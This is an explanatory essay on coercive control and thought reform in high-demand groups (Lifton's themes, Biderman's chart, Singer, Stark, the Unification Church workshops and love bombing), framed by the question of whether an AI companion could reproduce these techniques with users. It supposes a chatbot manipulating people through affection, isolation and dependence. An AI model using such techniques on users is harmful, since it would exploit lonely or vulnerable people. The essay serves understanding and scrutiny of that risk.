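# Coercive control techniques in high-demand groups and whether an AI companion could reproduce them

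## What thought reform and coercive control mean

Thought reform, in the sense that Robert Jay Lifton gave it in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), is an organised programme that tries to remake a person's beliefs and identity through confession and re-education. Lifton, a psychiatrist, was describing what the Chinese Communist Party did in its prisons and colleges around 1950. Coercive control is a continuing pattern of isolation, regulation, degradation and threat by which one party dominates another's daily life, and that term comes from research on partner abuse. Writers on high-demand groups have borrowed from both. (A high-demand group, religious or not, claims authority over most of its members' time, relationships, money and beliefs; many people would say "cult".)

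Five techniques recur in these literatures. Love bombing is intense early affection and attention that wins attachment and compliance. Incremental commitment leads a person to a large commitment through a series of small ones, each making the next easier to accept. Isolation reduces a person's contact with outsiders or trust in them. Information control shapes what information reaches a person and how they interpret it. Manufactured dependence is reliance that the controlling party creates by removing alternatives or weakening the person's confidence.

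The methods in all five accounts work at least partly through talk, which is why people now ask whether a chatbot could reproduce them over a long one-on-one relationship. But the guards, recruiters and husbands in the original studies also used confinement, money and physical violence, so a comparison with chatbots needs to identify which parts of each account depend on those.

### Brainwashing and the prison studies

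The American journalist Edward Hunter brought the word "brainwashing" into English in 1950, according to *Brainwashing the cybernetic spectator*, a study of the idea in 1960s film. He was translating a Chinese colloquialism, *hsi nao*, "wash brain". The Korean War made the word famous. In 1952 Colonel Frank Schwable and 35 other captured US airmen publicly confessed to germ warfare, and after the 1953 armistice 21 American prisoners and one British prisoner refused to go home. *On 'modified human agents'*, a history of the neuroscientist John Lilly and his period, says newspapers attributed the confessions and refusals to secret techniques based on Pavlov's work on conditioning.

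Lifton, an Air Force psychiatrist, stopped in Hong Kong on his way home in January 1954 and stayed for seventeen months. He interviewed twenty-five Westerners who had come out of Chinese prisons, thirteen of them missionaries, and fifteen Chinese intellectuals who had gone through thought reform in universities or "revolutionary colleges". He typically interviewed each Westerner for fifteen to twenty hours, starting within days of release. He saw some of the Chinese for more than a year, usually through an interpreter, and revisited many of the Westerners three or four years later.

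This was patient clinical work with people who had good reason to talk, but it cannot show how often thought reform succeeded because nobody drew a representative sample. Most of the Chinese subjects had left the mainland, often because they had reacted against the programme, while the people it had won over were still in China.

Lifton described thought reform as a process with two elements, confession, in which people exposed and renounced their past "evil", and re-education, which remade them in the Communist image. Officials combined coercion with a moral appeal that some people found stirring, and they regarded the process as a cure. Lifton admitted that he often could not tell where the moral appeal ended and the coercion began.

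In *Coercive Persuasion* (1961), Schein, Schneier and Barker studied American civilians from the same prisons. They interviewed only fifteen people, choosing prisoners who had met the full force of the programme and had either changed or held out. They asked readers to treat their conclusions as hypotheses. They dropped the word "brainwashing" because the prisoners were neither broken nor psychotic, and wrote instead that the prisoners "were coerced into allowing themselves to be persuaded".

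Edgar Schein's model of how this happened came from the psychologist Kurt Lewin, and it starts from the idea that a belief is a balance of pressures. Suppose a man believes that he must look after himself first. His father thought so, and generosity has cost him in the past; guilt and a wish to be liked push the other way. He explains away small disturbances and the belief stays put. To move it, someone has to take him through three stages:

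- **Unfreezing** upsets the balance until the person wants to change. In the prisons this meant lost sleep, constant accusation by cellmates, and a mail system that might pass on only the bad news.
- **Changing** gives the person somewhere to go. The captors supply arguments and information, and also people to imitate, chiefly cellmates who are further along in their own reform.
- **Refreezing** settles the new belief into the rest of the person's life, through reward and through the company of others who share it.

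If a person's belief depends on the people around them, it should weaken when they are among different people. This mostly happened after release, and lasting conversion was rare.

Albert Biderman, a social scientist working for the US Air Force, studied how interrogators got false confessions. He conducted long interviews with airmen whom the Chinese had returned after the Korean armistice. Of the 235 returned, about half had faced attempts to get a false confession from them. *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions from Air Force Prisoners of War* (Biderman, 1957) includes a chart of eight methods for making a prisoner comply: isolation, monopolisation of perception (a bare cell, darkness or glare, nothing to focus on except what the captor controls), exhaustion, threats, occasional indulgences, displays of omnipotence and omniscience, degradation, and the enforcement of trivial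 demands.

The first entry in Biderman's chart is isolation, which he said removes the social support that helps a prisoner resist and makes the prisoner dependent on the interrogator. This entry therefore covers two of the five techniques. Occasional favours are the closest entry to love bombing, although the person granting them also controls the prisoner's food. Petty rules, which build a habit of compliance, somewhat resemble incremental commitment.

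Biderman deliberately left torture out of his chart. Captors' attempts to get a confession were particularly likely to fail when they used violence. Making a prisoner stand at attention for hours, or in one case for a week with brief rests, had advantages for the interrogator, because the pain seemed to come from the prisoner's own body and he ended up fighting himself. Fear of violence still mattered a good deal, and captors maintained it with vague threats. Biderman was struck that there was "nothing new or spectacular" about these methods, which police and inquisitors had used for centuries. UC Davis' *Military Training Materials* traces a table in later US military training back to his chart.

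### Lifton's eight themes

Biderman's chart covers interrogation, but Lifton wanted criteria that would fit any environment, so that people could answer the recurring question of whether some school, party or church was "just like" brainwashing. Chapter 22 of his book sets out eight themes, and most later writing on high-demand groups refers back to it. Lifton did not use the names of the five techniques, so the right-hand column below matches them to his themes by content.

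| Theme | What Lifton meant by it | Techniques it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Milieu control | The group controls what members hear, read, write and say, and tries to reach their private thinking too | Control of information; isolation |
| Mystical manipulation | Leaders plan experiences that seem to arise spontaneously, and justify them by a higher purpose | Love bombing, where the warmth is planned; control of information |
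| Demand for purity | The world divides into pure and impure, and since nobody is ever pure enough, guilt never ends | Manufactured dependence; isolation |
| Cult of confession | Members expose their pasts and thoughts again and again, and admit to things they did not do | Incremental commitment; manufactured dependence |
| Sacred science | The doctrine is beyond question and also claims the exactness of science | Control of information |
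| Loading the language | Stock phrases close off hard questions before anyone has thought about them | Control of information; isolation |
| Doctrine over person | Where experience contradicts the doctrine, the member must reinterpret the experience | Control of information; manufactured dependence |
| Dispensing of existence | The group decides who has a right to exist, and outsiders may not have one | Isolation; manufactured dependence, through fear of leaving |

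Control of information appears in five of the eight rows. Love bombing and incremental commitment appear in only one each, and both matches are weak. This is unsurprising, because a prison does not need to attract people the police have already arrested. Groups that depend on volunteers do need to attract people, so the evidence for those two techniques has to come mainly from outside China.

### Groups that use no physical force

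Chinese prisons differ greatly from American religious groups, but *Extreme Influence*, an encyclopedia article on thought reform programmes, points out that the first studies already covered some programmes without confinement or assault. Some people volunteered for the revolutionary colleges because they thought the course would help their careers. The pressure there came from humiliation, guilt and the judgement of the peer group.

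By the late 1970s people were applying chapter 22 to new religious movements, sometimes in ways Lifton had not expected. In a 1989 preface he recalled hearing that "deprogrammers", who tried to talk recruits out of such groups, were using the chapter, and later that the groups' leaders were studying it too, ostensibly to distance their groups from the patterns it described. He defined a cult by three features: a charismatic leader who increasingly becomes the object of worship, patterns of thought reform, and exploitation of idealistic followers by those above them.

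Steven Hassan, one of the recruits, left the Unification Church in 1976 and credits Lifton's book with a large part in his leaving. His BITE model sorts a group's methods into control of behaviour, information, thought and emotion. It is more a checklist for families and former members than a theory of how people change. Hassan's *Robert Jay Lifton's Eight Criteria of Thought Reform* reprints a 1987 essay in which Lifton revised his themes for cults. Lifton noted that someone leaving a Chinese reform centre entered a society that promoted much the same ideas, whereas a cult is surrounded by a society that mostly dislikes it. A cult's leaders therefore have to manage the environment more closely, and a member who suddenly meets outside influences may shed the group's identity quite fast.

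The psychologist Margaret Singer went furthest in separating the idea from force. She held that imprisonment and open violence are unnecessary for changing people's attitudes and even get in the way, and that newer groups attack a person's sense of self where the Chinese programmes had mostly attacked political beliefs. She named six conditions for thought reform:

1. The person does not know that anyone has an agenda to change them.
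2. The group controls the person's time and surroundings.
3. It creates powerlessness, fear and dependency.
4. It suppresses old behaviour and attitudes.
5. It instils new ones.
6. It puts forward a closed system of logic that allows no criticism.

In her account, the order of events matters because each step has to be small enough that the person adapts without noticing. This is incremental commitment, though she doesn't call it that, and it supplies what the prison studies leave out.

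Her first condition also makes the model hard to test, because the model predicts that a controlled member will say she joined freely and knows what she is doing. Singer relied heavily on what former members told her, and people who left a group in anger may remember it differently from those who stayed or drifted away. Her list is useful for deciding what to look for, but researchers have disagreed for decades about whether a group that meets all six conditions gains the control she describes.

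### Coercive control in partner abuse

Evan Stark, who founded one of America's first shelters for battered women, approached domination through domestic violence. Courts and police treated domestic violence as a series of assaults and weighed each by its injuries. In *Coercive Control*, Stark (2007) used court records, interviews and FBI statistics to argue that this missed most of what was happening. His cases include men who made their partners keep food logs and dictated how they dressed and spoke, which leaves no physical injury. He classed the whole pattern as a liberty crime, with assault as one of its means. As a witness in the 2019 appeal of Sally Challen, who had killed her husband, he told the London court that coercive control "is designed to subjugate and dominate, not merely to hurt".

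Stark describes coercive control as a pattern of abuse that continues between episodes of violence. One tactic often sets up a worse one, and someone who looks at any single day may see little wrong. In an older model, which Cicchetti's *Understanding Coercive Control* associates with the psychologist Lenore Walker, violence comes in cycles of separate episodes.

The concept of coercive control draws directly on studies of prisoners of war. *Bidermans Chart of Coercion Applied to Domestic Violence*, a guide for survivors, credits Ann Jones, Susan Schechter and Stark with extending Biderman's list of coercive methods to abuse in the home. Lisa Fontes, who has also written a book on coercive control, says in Veteran Feminists of America's *Evan Stark Obit* (2024) that Stark applied an obscure concept from the literature on prisoners of war and cults to domestic abuse. Some advocates use the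 old chart unchanged. The version in University of Strathclyde's *Biderman's Chart of Coercion* still lists monotonous food and darkness or bright light among the variants of its methods.

Coercive control closely resembles hostage-taking in how it isolates the victim, but less so in other ways. Like hostages, abused partners often lose access to money, food, transport and the telephone while the abuser cuts them off from family and friends. But Post (2010), in the review *NEW Coercive Control*, lists three ways in which coercive control, as Stark describes it, differs from other "capture crimes". The abuser tailors the control to one person he knows well. He controls her even when she is at work or at the shops, without physically confining her. The control is also gendered, because it relies on existing inequalities between men and women. Stark doubted that the concept would apply far beyond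 intimate relationships, which is a reason for caution in applying it to a religious group, and even more so to software.

Thought reform also differs from coercive control in that it aims to change beliefs, so the confession has to be sincere. An abusive husband may not care what his wife believes as long as she is home by six. Some high-demand groups want to control both beliefs and conduct. What a chatbot could do to someone may differ between the two.

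### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and coercive control

People don't clearly distinguish these four words in ordinary use. For example, a man might want his partner, Maria, to stop having dinner with her sister on Fridays.

Suppose a man wants to stop Maria from going to dinner with her sister. If he truthfully tells her that her sister borrowed money twice and never repaid it, he is using persuasion. Maria can check the claim, weigh it and still go to dinner. If he invents a story that her sister laughs at her behind her back, or fakes a headache every Friday at five, he is using manipulation, which works only as long as Maria does not see what he is doing. If he threatens to lock her out of the flat for going, he is using coercion. Maria fully understands the choice, but he has made the consequence of going too severe for her to accept.

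Coercive control takes months to establish. He reads Maria's messages, keeps her wages, tells her that she is stupid, and sets rules about when she must be home and whom she may phone. Some of this is manipulation, some is coercion, and occasionally he just makes an argument. Eventually Maria stops mentioning Fridays and he no longer has to threaten anything, so a recording of them eating supper that evening would not reveal the control.

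A single message can be persuasive or manipulative, and a single threat can coerce, but identifying coercive control requires evidence about the relationship over time. Laboratory studies of influence seldom provide such evidence, and neither do most safety tests of chatbots, which score one reply at a time.

### AI companions and assistants

An AI companion is a chatbot built or configured for a continuing social or romantic relationship, such as Replika or one of the personas on Character.AI. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the category by its purpose, which is sustained social and emotional interaction rather than answering questions or helping with separate tasks. An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. Some people also treat an assistant as a confidant or partner, and a few set out to build that kind of relationship.

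Most people who use AI for companionship or emotional support use general-purpose assistants, so looking only at companion apps would miss them. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults before a month-long trial. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. General-purpose systems such as ChatGPT accounted for 68% of this use, compared with 5% for products designed for companionship.

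American figures are lower. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) reports that one in ten of the 5,119 US adults surveyed in February 2026 said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, about one in five used them for emotional support. Pew also found that roughly half of US adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024. About one chatbot user in five therefore turns to them for emotional support or advice.

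Much of the gap between the two countries probably comes from differences in the questions. The British survey combined company, social interaction and emotional support in one question, while Pew asked about support and companionship separately. The British respondents matched the census, but they had signed up to talk to an AI for a month, which may have attracted people who already liked doing so. Estimates for American teenagers vary even more. Nguyen and colleagues cite surveys in which 16% use chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice, while Kirk and colleagues mention reports of companionship use as high as 70%.

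Most of these people are occasional users, and asking a chatbot for advice after a bad day is very different from the relationships that Stark or Lifton described. Fewer people use AI often enough that they could have a long one-on-one relationship with it. In the British sample, 8% used AI for company or support every week and 4% every day.

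## How much control such groups achieve

A group can succeed at recruiting people, keeping them or permanently changing their beliefs without succeeding at the other two. Prisons show what happens to people's beliefs once the pressure stops, but they reveal little about joining or staying.

### After the prisons and camps

All forty of Lifton's subjects cooperated with their captors in some way, such as by signing public statements or confessions, according to the encyclopedia article *Brainwashing (Debate)*. Lasting belief was much rarer. Lifton counted one successful convert among his twenty-five Westerners, a Jesuit he calls Father Simon, and had heard of one or possibly two more among scores of other released prisoners. The article gives two converts among all forty subjects. Three or four years after release, most of the Westerners were more hostile to Communism than they had been before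 their arrest.

They had not simply been acting in prison. Fifteen of the twenty-five came out openly confused about who they were and what they believed. A French doctor whom Lifton calls Charles Vincent had absorbed much of the ideology in his cell, and when he reached Hong Kong he trusted neither the Communist world nor the one he had come back to. He missed the order of prison life until he came to trust his new surroundings. Four years later, Lifton still found guilt among his subjects, and a dread of being totally controlled again. They also consistently told him that the ordeal had made them more confident and more sensitive to other people.

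China expelled these men and women into societies that rejected what the prisons had taught them, so their histories show only how long the new beliefs lasted without support.

The American figures from Korea cover far more people. *POW* (1955), a report by the Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War to the US Secretary of Defense, counts 7,190 Americans captured, of whom 2,730 died in the camps and 4,428 came back. Another 21, about one in 200 of the survivors, refused to go home, and the committee thought few of them were sincere converts. Some were accused of informing on fellow prisoners, so they had good reason to stay away. *Brainwashing (Debate)* reports that eleven of the 21 asked to come home within several years.

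Refusing repatriation is a poor measure of belief. Far more prisoners on the other side refused. *The Hijacked War* reports that the neutral commission holding them handed over 14,220 Chinese and 7,574 North Koreans who would not go home. Prisoners also changed sides in the American Civil War, long before anyone had heard of thought reform. By the committee's count, about 3,170 Union prisoners joined the Southern forces and 5,452 Southern prisoners joined the Union army.

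The captors in Korea got much more compliance than conversion from their prisoners. Of 78 men under various forms of duress, 38 (36 by other counts) signed confessions to germ warfare. Nearly all the prisoners told interrogators more than their name, rank, number and date of birth. About a third of the survivors collaborated in some way, according to *Brainwashing (Debate)*, although the armed services suspected only 192 men, one in 23, of serious misconduct.

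The committee wanted to reassure the public about its soldiers, but its judgement does not affect the number who stayed behind. A bigger limitation is that most of the prisoners never experienced the full set of methods. The committee found that captors used slow, individual pressure on some men to extract confessions and gave the rest lectures, study groups and propaganda. The figure of one in 200 therefore mainly measures the effect of mass indoctrination under terrible conditions.

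### The Unification Church workshops

The best figures on joining a voluntary group come from the Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon founded in Korea and whose members newspapers called Moonies. In the 1970s, many parents believed that it had brainwashed their adult children. The British sociologist Eileen Barker studied how well-educated young people came to join, and *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (Barker, 2011) describes her approach.

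She needed about two years to get access on her own terms. She insisted on independent funding, which came from Britain's Social Science Research Council, and on a complete list of British members so that she could choose interviewees at random. The interviews usually lasted eight hours or more. She also gave questionnaires to members and control groups, and lived in the movement's centres for days or weeks at a time.

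Throughout 1979 she tracked more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area, the setting where the brainwashing supposedly took place. Ninety per cent of them did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. According to a review of her book in The Spectator (1984), of every hundred people who volunteered for a two-day workshop, ten joined for more than a week and four were full-time members two years later.

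Marc Galanter, an American psychiatrist, followed 104 potential recruits in the United States at around the same time. Barker calls his results remarkably similar to hers, which makes it less likely that the London workshops were unusually ineffective. But if about one in ten joined, his sample included only about ten joiners, too few to show much about how they differed from the others.

The Unification Church's workshops did influence people. In *Brainwashing and the Moonies*, the anthropologist Galanti (1984) reports on a three-day workshop she attended under an assumed identity at a training camp in Northern California. She expected brainwashing and did not find it. She found that members used subtle and powerful methods of socialisation, which worked on her even though she expected someone to try to change her mind.

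If the workshop's technique were irresistible, far more than four per cent of guests would still have been members two years after their weekend. But members worked long hours handing out tracts and selling flowers in the street, and had to be ready to marry someone they had never met, so something had a large effect on the few who stayed. It is impossible to tell from Barker's figures how much of that effect the workshop caused, because people were not randomly assigned to attend, and those who accepted an invitation to a religious weekend may already have been looking for a different life. Barker thought it unlikely that members had either lost all choice or chosen without any outside influence.

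### Members who leave unaided

People who grow up in a movement are exposed to it for much longer than any workshop guest. Barker later found that a large majority of the first cohort of children raised in the Unification Church had also left.

Other groups also lost most of their members. The sociologist James Richardson noted that more than 57,000 people had joined the Family, formerly the Children of God, over 25 years, but that it had only about 3,000 adult members by the end. He doubted that the Unification Church had ever had more than 10,000 members in the United States. Head counts like these don't show how long a group held people, because someone who left after fifteen days counts the same as someone who left after fifteen years.

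The average time that former members spent in their groups varies with the sample surveyed. Michael Langone surveyed 301 former members of 101 groups, who had stayed 6.7 years on average. Sixty per cent had left without any intervention, and 13% had gone through deprogramming, in which people hired by the family typically held a member captive until he or she renounced the group. Conway, Siegelman and Coggins had earlier surveyed 426 former members, 44% of them from the Unification Church. Respondents to that survey had stayed 2.7 years on average, and 70% had gone through deprogramming. Neither survey can show what share of members eventually leave, because both covered only people who had left.

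Much of the testimony about mind control in the brainwashing dispute came from people who had been deprogrammed. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, a review of the sociological research, observes that supporters of the brainwashing thesis had rarely studied current members and relied mainly on former ones, especially the deprogrammed. Several studies had found that people who left on their own were much less critical of the groups.

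Richardson's explanation was that deprogramming teaches people to describe their past as brainwashing. Families may also have paid for deprogramming in the worst cases, so that these members had more to condemn. A simple comparison of the two sets of former members cannot distinguish between these explanations. Current members are not neutral witnesses either. Barker found that they stressed their movement's good points and kept quiet about the rest. Former members are the only people willing to talk about some events that happened in private. Their accounts are good evidence that something happened, but they do not reliably show how often it happens.

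### The argument over brainwashing

By the mid-1980s, psychologists and psychiatrists tended to see membership as something a group does to a victim, while sociologists tended to reject that view, although Barker's review names exceptions on both sides. This may be partly because clinicians mostly met people who had left in distress, whereas sociologists lived with current members.

Dick Anthony, a forensic psychologist, helped persuade several courts to exclude Margaret Singer's testimony on brainwashing. Anthony and Robbins (2004), in *Conversion and "Brainwashing" in New Religious Movements*, describe what they call the extrinsic model, in which outside forces overwhelm a passive person, who can no longer exercise free will. The person's earlier motives hardly matter in this model, and the group uses trance and conditioning to lay a false self over the real one. Anthony and Robbins argue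 that research on recruits contradicts this picture and that Lifton and Schein never held it. They accept that some movements are authoritarian and have manipulative leaders, but they explain conversion as an interaction between such movements and people whose sense of identity already inclines them towards one.

Some people held a view close to the extrinsic model. Anthony and Robbins quote Singer's claim that cults create a bond in many ways "far more powerful than gun-at-the-head methods of influence". That claim is very hard to defend, because Barker found that only about four in a hundred guests stayed.

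*Attacks on Peripheral vs Central Elements of Self*, an article on Singer's side of the dispute, makes a more modest claim. It describes organisations that first change part of a person's worldview, then have peers monitor the person and report back, and use psychological, social and material sanctions to shape behaviour. Together, these methods can make someone "a highly deployable agent" of the organisation. The claim concerns how people behave while a group is supervising them, so it is not refuted by high turnover among members, who are no longer supervised once they leave.

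A different objection is that the idea of brainwashing is circular. Introvigne points out in *Brainwashing* that critics call a group a cult because it brainwashes people, then infer the brainwashing on the grounds that nobody would otherwise accept such strange beliefs. He thinks these critics claim to judge what groups do but actually target unpopular creeds. He accepts that some groups are harmful, and uses the term "criminal religious movements" for those that commit terrorism, violence or sexual abuse. He thinks the state should prosecute their members for those crimes. His objection succeeds against anyone who infers control from odd beliefs, but it is weaker against a theory that lists in advance what an observer should look for, such as confession sessions or punishment for talking to outsiders.

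In 1983 the American Psychological Association set up a task force under Singer on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion and control. The association's Board of Social and Ethical Responsibility rejected the task force's report in 1987 for lacking scientific rigour and even-handedness, but said in its memo that it did not have enough information to take a position of its own. The board did not rule that brainwashing does not exist, though people sometimes cite its decision as if it had.

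American courts reached mixed results on brainwashing claims, and *Brainwashing (Debate)* describes several of the cases. In 1977 a California appeals court overturned an order giving parents custody of five adult members of the Unification Church, partly because examining coercive persuasion would have required the court to judge whether a faith was legitimate. In 1988 the California Supreme Court allowed brainwashing claims in fraud cases involving flagrant deception. Two years later a federal judge excluded mind-control testimony from a criminal trial because it lacked scientific standing. The courts based these rulings on religious freedom and the rules of evidence, and did not produce new data about what happens to members.

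### Exit costs and bounded choice

The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki tried to defend the concept of brainwashing by using it to explain how groups keep members rather than how they recruit them. In his theory, brainwashing keeps people who have already converted in the group by raising their exit costs, meaning what they would lose or suffer by leaving.

Zablocki (2005) uses "free" as an economist would, meaning that the more a person must give up to do something, the less free they are to do it. By this definition, people can become less free without losing their free will. Suppose a woman has given a group her savings, married inside it and come to believe that people who leave are damned. She could leave at any time, but she would lose her home, her husband and, as she sees it, her soul. According to *Brainwashing (Debate)*, Zablocki thought that brainwashing might work on only a small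 number of members, and that they might take part voluntarily.

Recruitment rates cannot test this theory, because nine in ten of Barker's workshop guests never reached the stage it describes. Turnover is a better test, because a group that is good at making it hard to leave should lose fewer members. Yet most of the people who joined after the London workshops had left within two years. Zablocki could reply that these people had not yet been through the process. That reply is reasonable if someone recorded who had been through it before anyone left. If researchers decide afterwards, based on who stayed, his theory becomes as circular as the one Introvigne attacks.

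A proper test would follow members of the same group from the day they joined and compare how often people leave after intensive confession and supervision with how often people leave without them. It would also have to account for the least committed members leaving first, which makes those still there after five years look more attached than the average recruit even if the group has done nothing to them. Barker's counts were not designed to make this comparison.

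Zablocki's article is mostly a reply to a 103-page critique by Anthony. He divided the critique into 98 propositions and asked whether each one disputed his theory, was relevant to it and was correct. He concluded that none met all three criteria. That tally is weak evidence because he was judging criticism of his own work, but two of his points are sound without it. First, a theory can be sound even if what it describes is rare. Second, a theory can describe how a group puts pressure on people without explaining why some of them resist. Psychologists, for example, described the pressure to conform to a group before using that finding to study who is immune to it. Zablocki also wrote that he was only trying to convince readers that researchers could find out whether brainwashing happens in new religious movements, not that it does.

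Janja Lalich, a sociologist, studied the same puzzle from the member's point of view. She had spent about ten years in a small Marxist-Leninist party in California, and in *Bounded Choice* (2004) she compared it with Heaven's Gate, whose members killed themselves in 1997. She described four features that together close off a member's options: a charismatic leader, a belief system that promises complete personal transformation, formal rules, and informal pressure from other members. The book's title echoes "bounded rationality", the economist Herbert Simon's term for how people decide with limited time and information.

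A member in this situation still reasons and makes choices, but the group has narrowed the options she can take seriously. An act that looks senseless from outside may therefore follow logically from her beliefs. This could explain why committed members sincerely say they are free, which Singer's conditions treated almost as a symptom. The idea of bounded choice rests on close study of two groups, one of them the author's own and the other famous for how it ended. Two cases are not enough to establish how many groups produce bounded choice, or how many of their members reach it.

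### What each side can still claim

The evidence on recruitment supports the critics of the brainwashing theory. Most people who attend a workshop leave without joining, and *Brainwashing (Debate)* reports that the movements became worse at recruiting over time, the opposite of what one would expect if they had perfected a technique. The popular alternative, that people who join are abnormally weak, also has little support, because psychological tests mostly found no such weakness when they compared converts with the general population. A group still wrongs people if it hides its name or purpose until they are attached to it, even if most of them later leave.

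The case for control is stronger on retention, but the evidence is thin. *Brainwashing (Debate)* notes that deprogramming worked best on recent recruits who had not yet formed strong ties to the group. An exit-cost theory would predict this, but people who were already more committed may also have formed more ties. Turnover is too high for these groups to be holding most of their members, but they may still have a strong hold on a minority, and a minority can be large enough for a disaster, as the deaths at Peoples Temple showed. Similarly, a high cancellation rate for AI companions would show that most users can stop, but very little about the few who talk to one every day for years.

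There is little evidence that anyone can install a lasting new belief against a person's inclinations. The CIA tried to do this in the 1950s and 1960s, using pain, sensory deprivation and hypnosis. *Brainwashing (Debate)* reports that the experiments destabilised their subjects psychologically but did not implant new attitudes. Anthony and Robbins cite a 1956 review by Hinkle and Wolff, which concluded that the prisoners in Korea who went beyond forced compliance had already been somewhat sympathetic to their captors' ideas.

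Singer's side can fairly reply that a belief does not have to last to do damage. Several of Lifton's subjects spent years getting over ideas they had consciously rejected. The captors also did not always need belief. A germ-warfare confession served its purpose once it was public, whatever the airman thought by the time he got home.

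## Love bombing

Guests at a Unification Church workshop could leave, so the church had to make them want to stay. In California in the 1970s, it did this largely with affection, a practice its members called "love bombing".

The Daily Omnivore's *Love Bombing* (2012) quotes a translated 1978 speech in which Sun Myung Moon praised followers for smiling even at four in the morning and added, "This is why we talk about love bomb". He was describing how a happy member should look, and members had evidently been using the phrase already. Chris Edwards, a Yale graduate who joined Moon's movement in 1975, remembered a volleyball game in which the teams chanted "Bomb with Love", according to a review of his memoir in The New York Review of Books. Margaret Singer later used the term critically in *Cults in Our Midst*, describing a coordinated effort, usually directed by leaders, in which established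 members flood a newcomer with flattery, affectionate touch and attention to every remark.

### The California workshops

The most detailed sequence of events comes from a lawsuit decided by the Supreme Court of California, *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988). The court was deciding whether two former members should get a trial, so it interpreted the evidence in their favour, and no jury had tested that evidence. The church conceded, for the purposes of that argument, that its recruiters had lied about who they were.

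David Molko was 27, had just passed the Pennsylvania bar examination and did not know what to do next. On a Sunday in January 1979, two men approached him at a San Francisco bus stop and invited him to dinner with their "international community". He asked whether they had a religious connection, and they said no. At dinner, the members kept him apart from the other guests and talked to him constantly. He then heard a lecture on social problems and saw a slide show about the group's farm at Boonville. A van was leaving for the farm in a few minutes. Molko said he had nothing with him and would rather think about it, but they promised to provide whatever he needed. He signed a form and left fifteen minutes later.

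When he got up the next morning, a member got up too and walked with him to the bathroom. Exercise, lectures, group discussion, singing and personal testimonies filled the day. On Tuesday he asked to go back to the city. The members told him that he was free to go, that the bus left at three in the morning, and that he really ought to stay for what was coming. He stayed, and learned on the twelfth day that he was with the Unification Church.

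Molko's case was about deception, so the court's account contains little about affection, but Edwards's memoir has much more. Edwards had left college lonely, and his girlfriend had left him for someone else. His hosts piled brownies on his plate and seemed fascinated by him. At Boonville they gave him hot chocolate and marshmallows. When he joined in the group's activities, he got more hugs, compliments and sweets. Once he was a member, he learned to treat recruits the same way, smiling constantly and aiming his gaze two inches behind their eyes.

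Recruits were often attracted to one person. In New Oxford Review's *A Summer With the Moonies*, the writer stayed on mainly because a lively woman named Sybil had left her own group to come and talk. Kinfolk mentions a former recruit who testified that he went to his first meeting because he thought the women inviting him were flirting.

The anthropologist Galanti found that love bombing affected her even when she recognized it. At Camp K, the group's other retreat, she slept well and ate constantly, and by then the church was telling visitors its name at the door. One morning a member called Jane told her that she was one of the most open people she had ever met. Galanti thought "love bombing" and enjoyed the compliment anyway. After she mentioned that she liked to dance, the group got her to choreograph a dance for fifteen people in about five minutes. At least a dozen of them praised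 the result, and she enjoyed that too, though she knew it was silly. Her "spiritual father" also kept insisting how alike they were, but she found this too obvious to have any effect.

Galanti accepted none of the doctrine, but when a friend who had left the church picked her up at the end of the weekend, she told him she had had a great time and asked him to remind her what was so bad about the Moonies. Her experience shows that a person can recognise love bombing while it is happening and still respond to it. She was one observer who had gone looking for manipulation, so her weekend can't show how most guests felt.

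### Why affection might work

One proposed mechanism is reciprocity, the feeling that a kindness creates a debt. Galanti felt guilty about deceiving Jane and another woman even though she knew that they wanted something from her. In a 1971 experiment by the psychologist Dennis Regan, students who had received an unrequested soft drink from another participant later bought about twice as many raffle tickets from him. Raffle tickets are a small purchase, however. Reciprocity could plausibly explain why a guest agrees to stay one more day at the farm, but it is a poor explanation for why members spend years selling flowers.

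The evidence better supports relief from loneliness as a reason for joining. Tracy Leal, the other former member in Molko's case, was 19 and had found her university large and impersonal. According to a dissenting passage in *Leal v. Holy Spirit Ass'n for Unification of World Christianity*, the same case under another name, Molko already felt drawn to the group by its brotherly love on his second day at Boonville. The trial judge had concluded that both joined because the church eased worries they already had.

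Larger studies support this. Richardson (1993), in *A Social Psychological Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims About Recruitment to New Religions*, reviews research in which members of such groups often felt better after joining, including Marc Galanter's work on what he called a "relief effect". Richardson uses this against the brainwashing theory, since people who feel better have an ordinary reason to stay. That is a fair argument, but people whom the group made miserable would have been more likely to leave before anyone measured them. A recruiter may also be counting on the relief, even when it is real.

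Writers on abuse put the most emphasis on affection that later becomes conditional. Once someone needs the warmth, the other party can withhold it. Nebraska Medicine's *What is love bombing, and what does it look like?* describes partners who become so attached that they want to stay however badly the other person treats them. In the religious groups, Edwards's hugs and sweets are an example of affection used to reward compliance. Barker's *In God's Name* describes a slightly different pattern in another movement. A woman she calls Amy, who later went to prison for her part in an attempted hijacking, at first thought she had joined a loving community. But she found it hard to make friends because leaders separated members who grew close, and she became lonely among her "brothers and sisters".

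Amy's story fits the theory, but leaders who enforce celibacy might separate friends without any plan to ration affection. Almost all the evidence for this mechanism comes from such histories, and people who were treated badly after a warm start are the most likely to tell them. In *Brainwashed! Scholars of Cults Accuse Each Other of Bad Faith*, Barker says that groups use love bombing and guilt to keep members in, "but it doesn't work". Love bombing also had limits as a way to recruit people, since nine in ten of her London guests did not join.

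### Telling it apart from kindness

In love bombing, someone uses affection to win another person's attachment and compliance. People can be warm without trying to get anything. Flatterers often do want something, but flattery can be as brief as a single sentence and may not create a bond. Courtship is harder to distinguish from love bombing because it can also be sudden and intense, and it openly aims at attachment.

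The psychiatrist Dale Archer distinguishes courtship from love bombing by what happens once two people are a couple. If the affection continues and the person's actions match their words, it probably wasn't love bombing. The test is sensible, but nobody can apply it in the first month, when it would be most useful. It would also miss a group that stayed affectionate for years towards members who obeyed.

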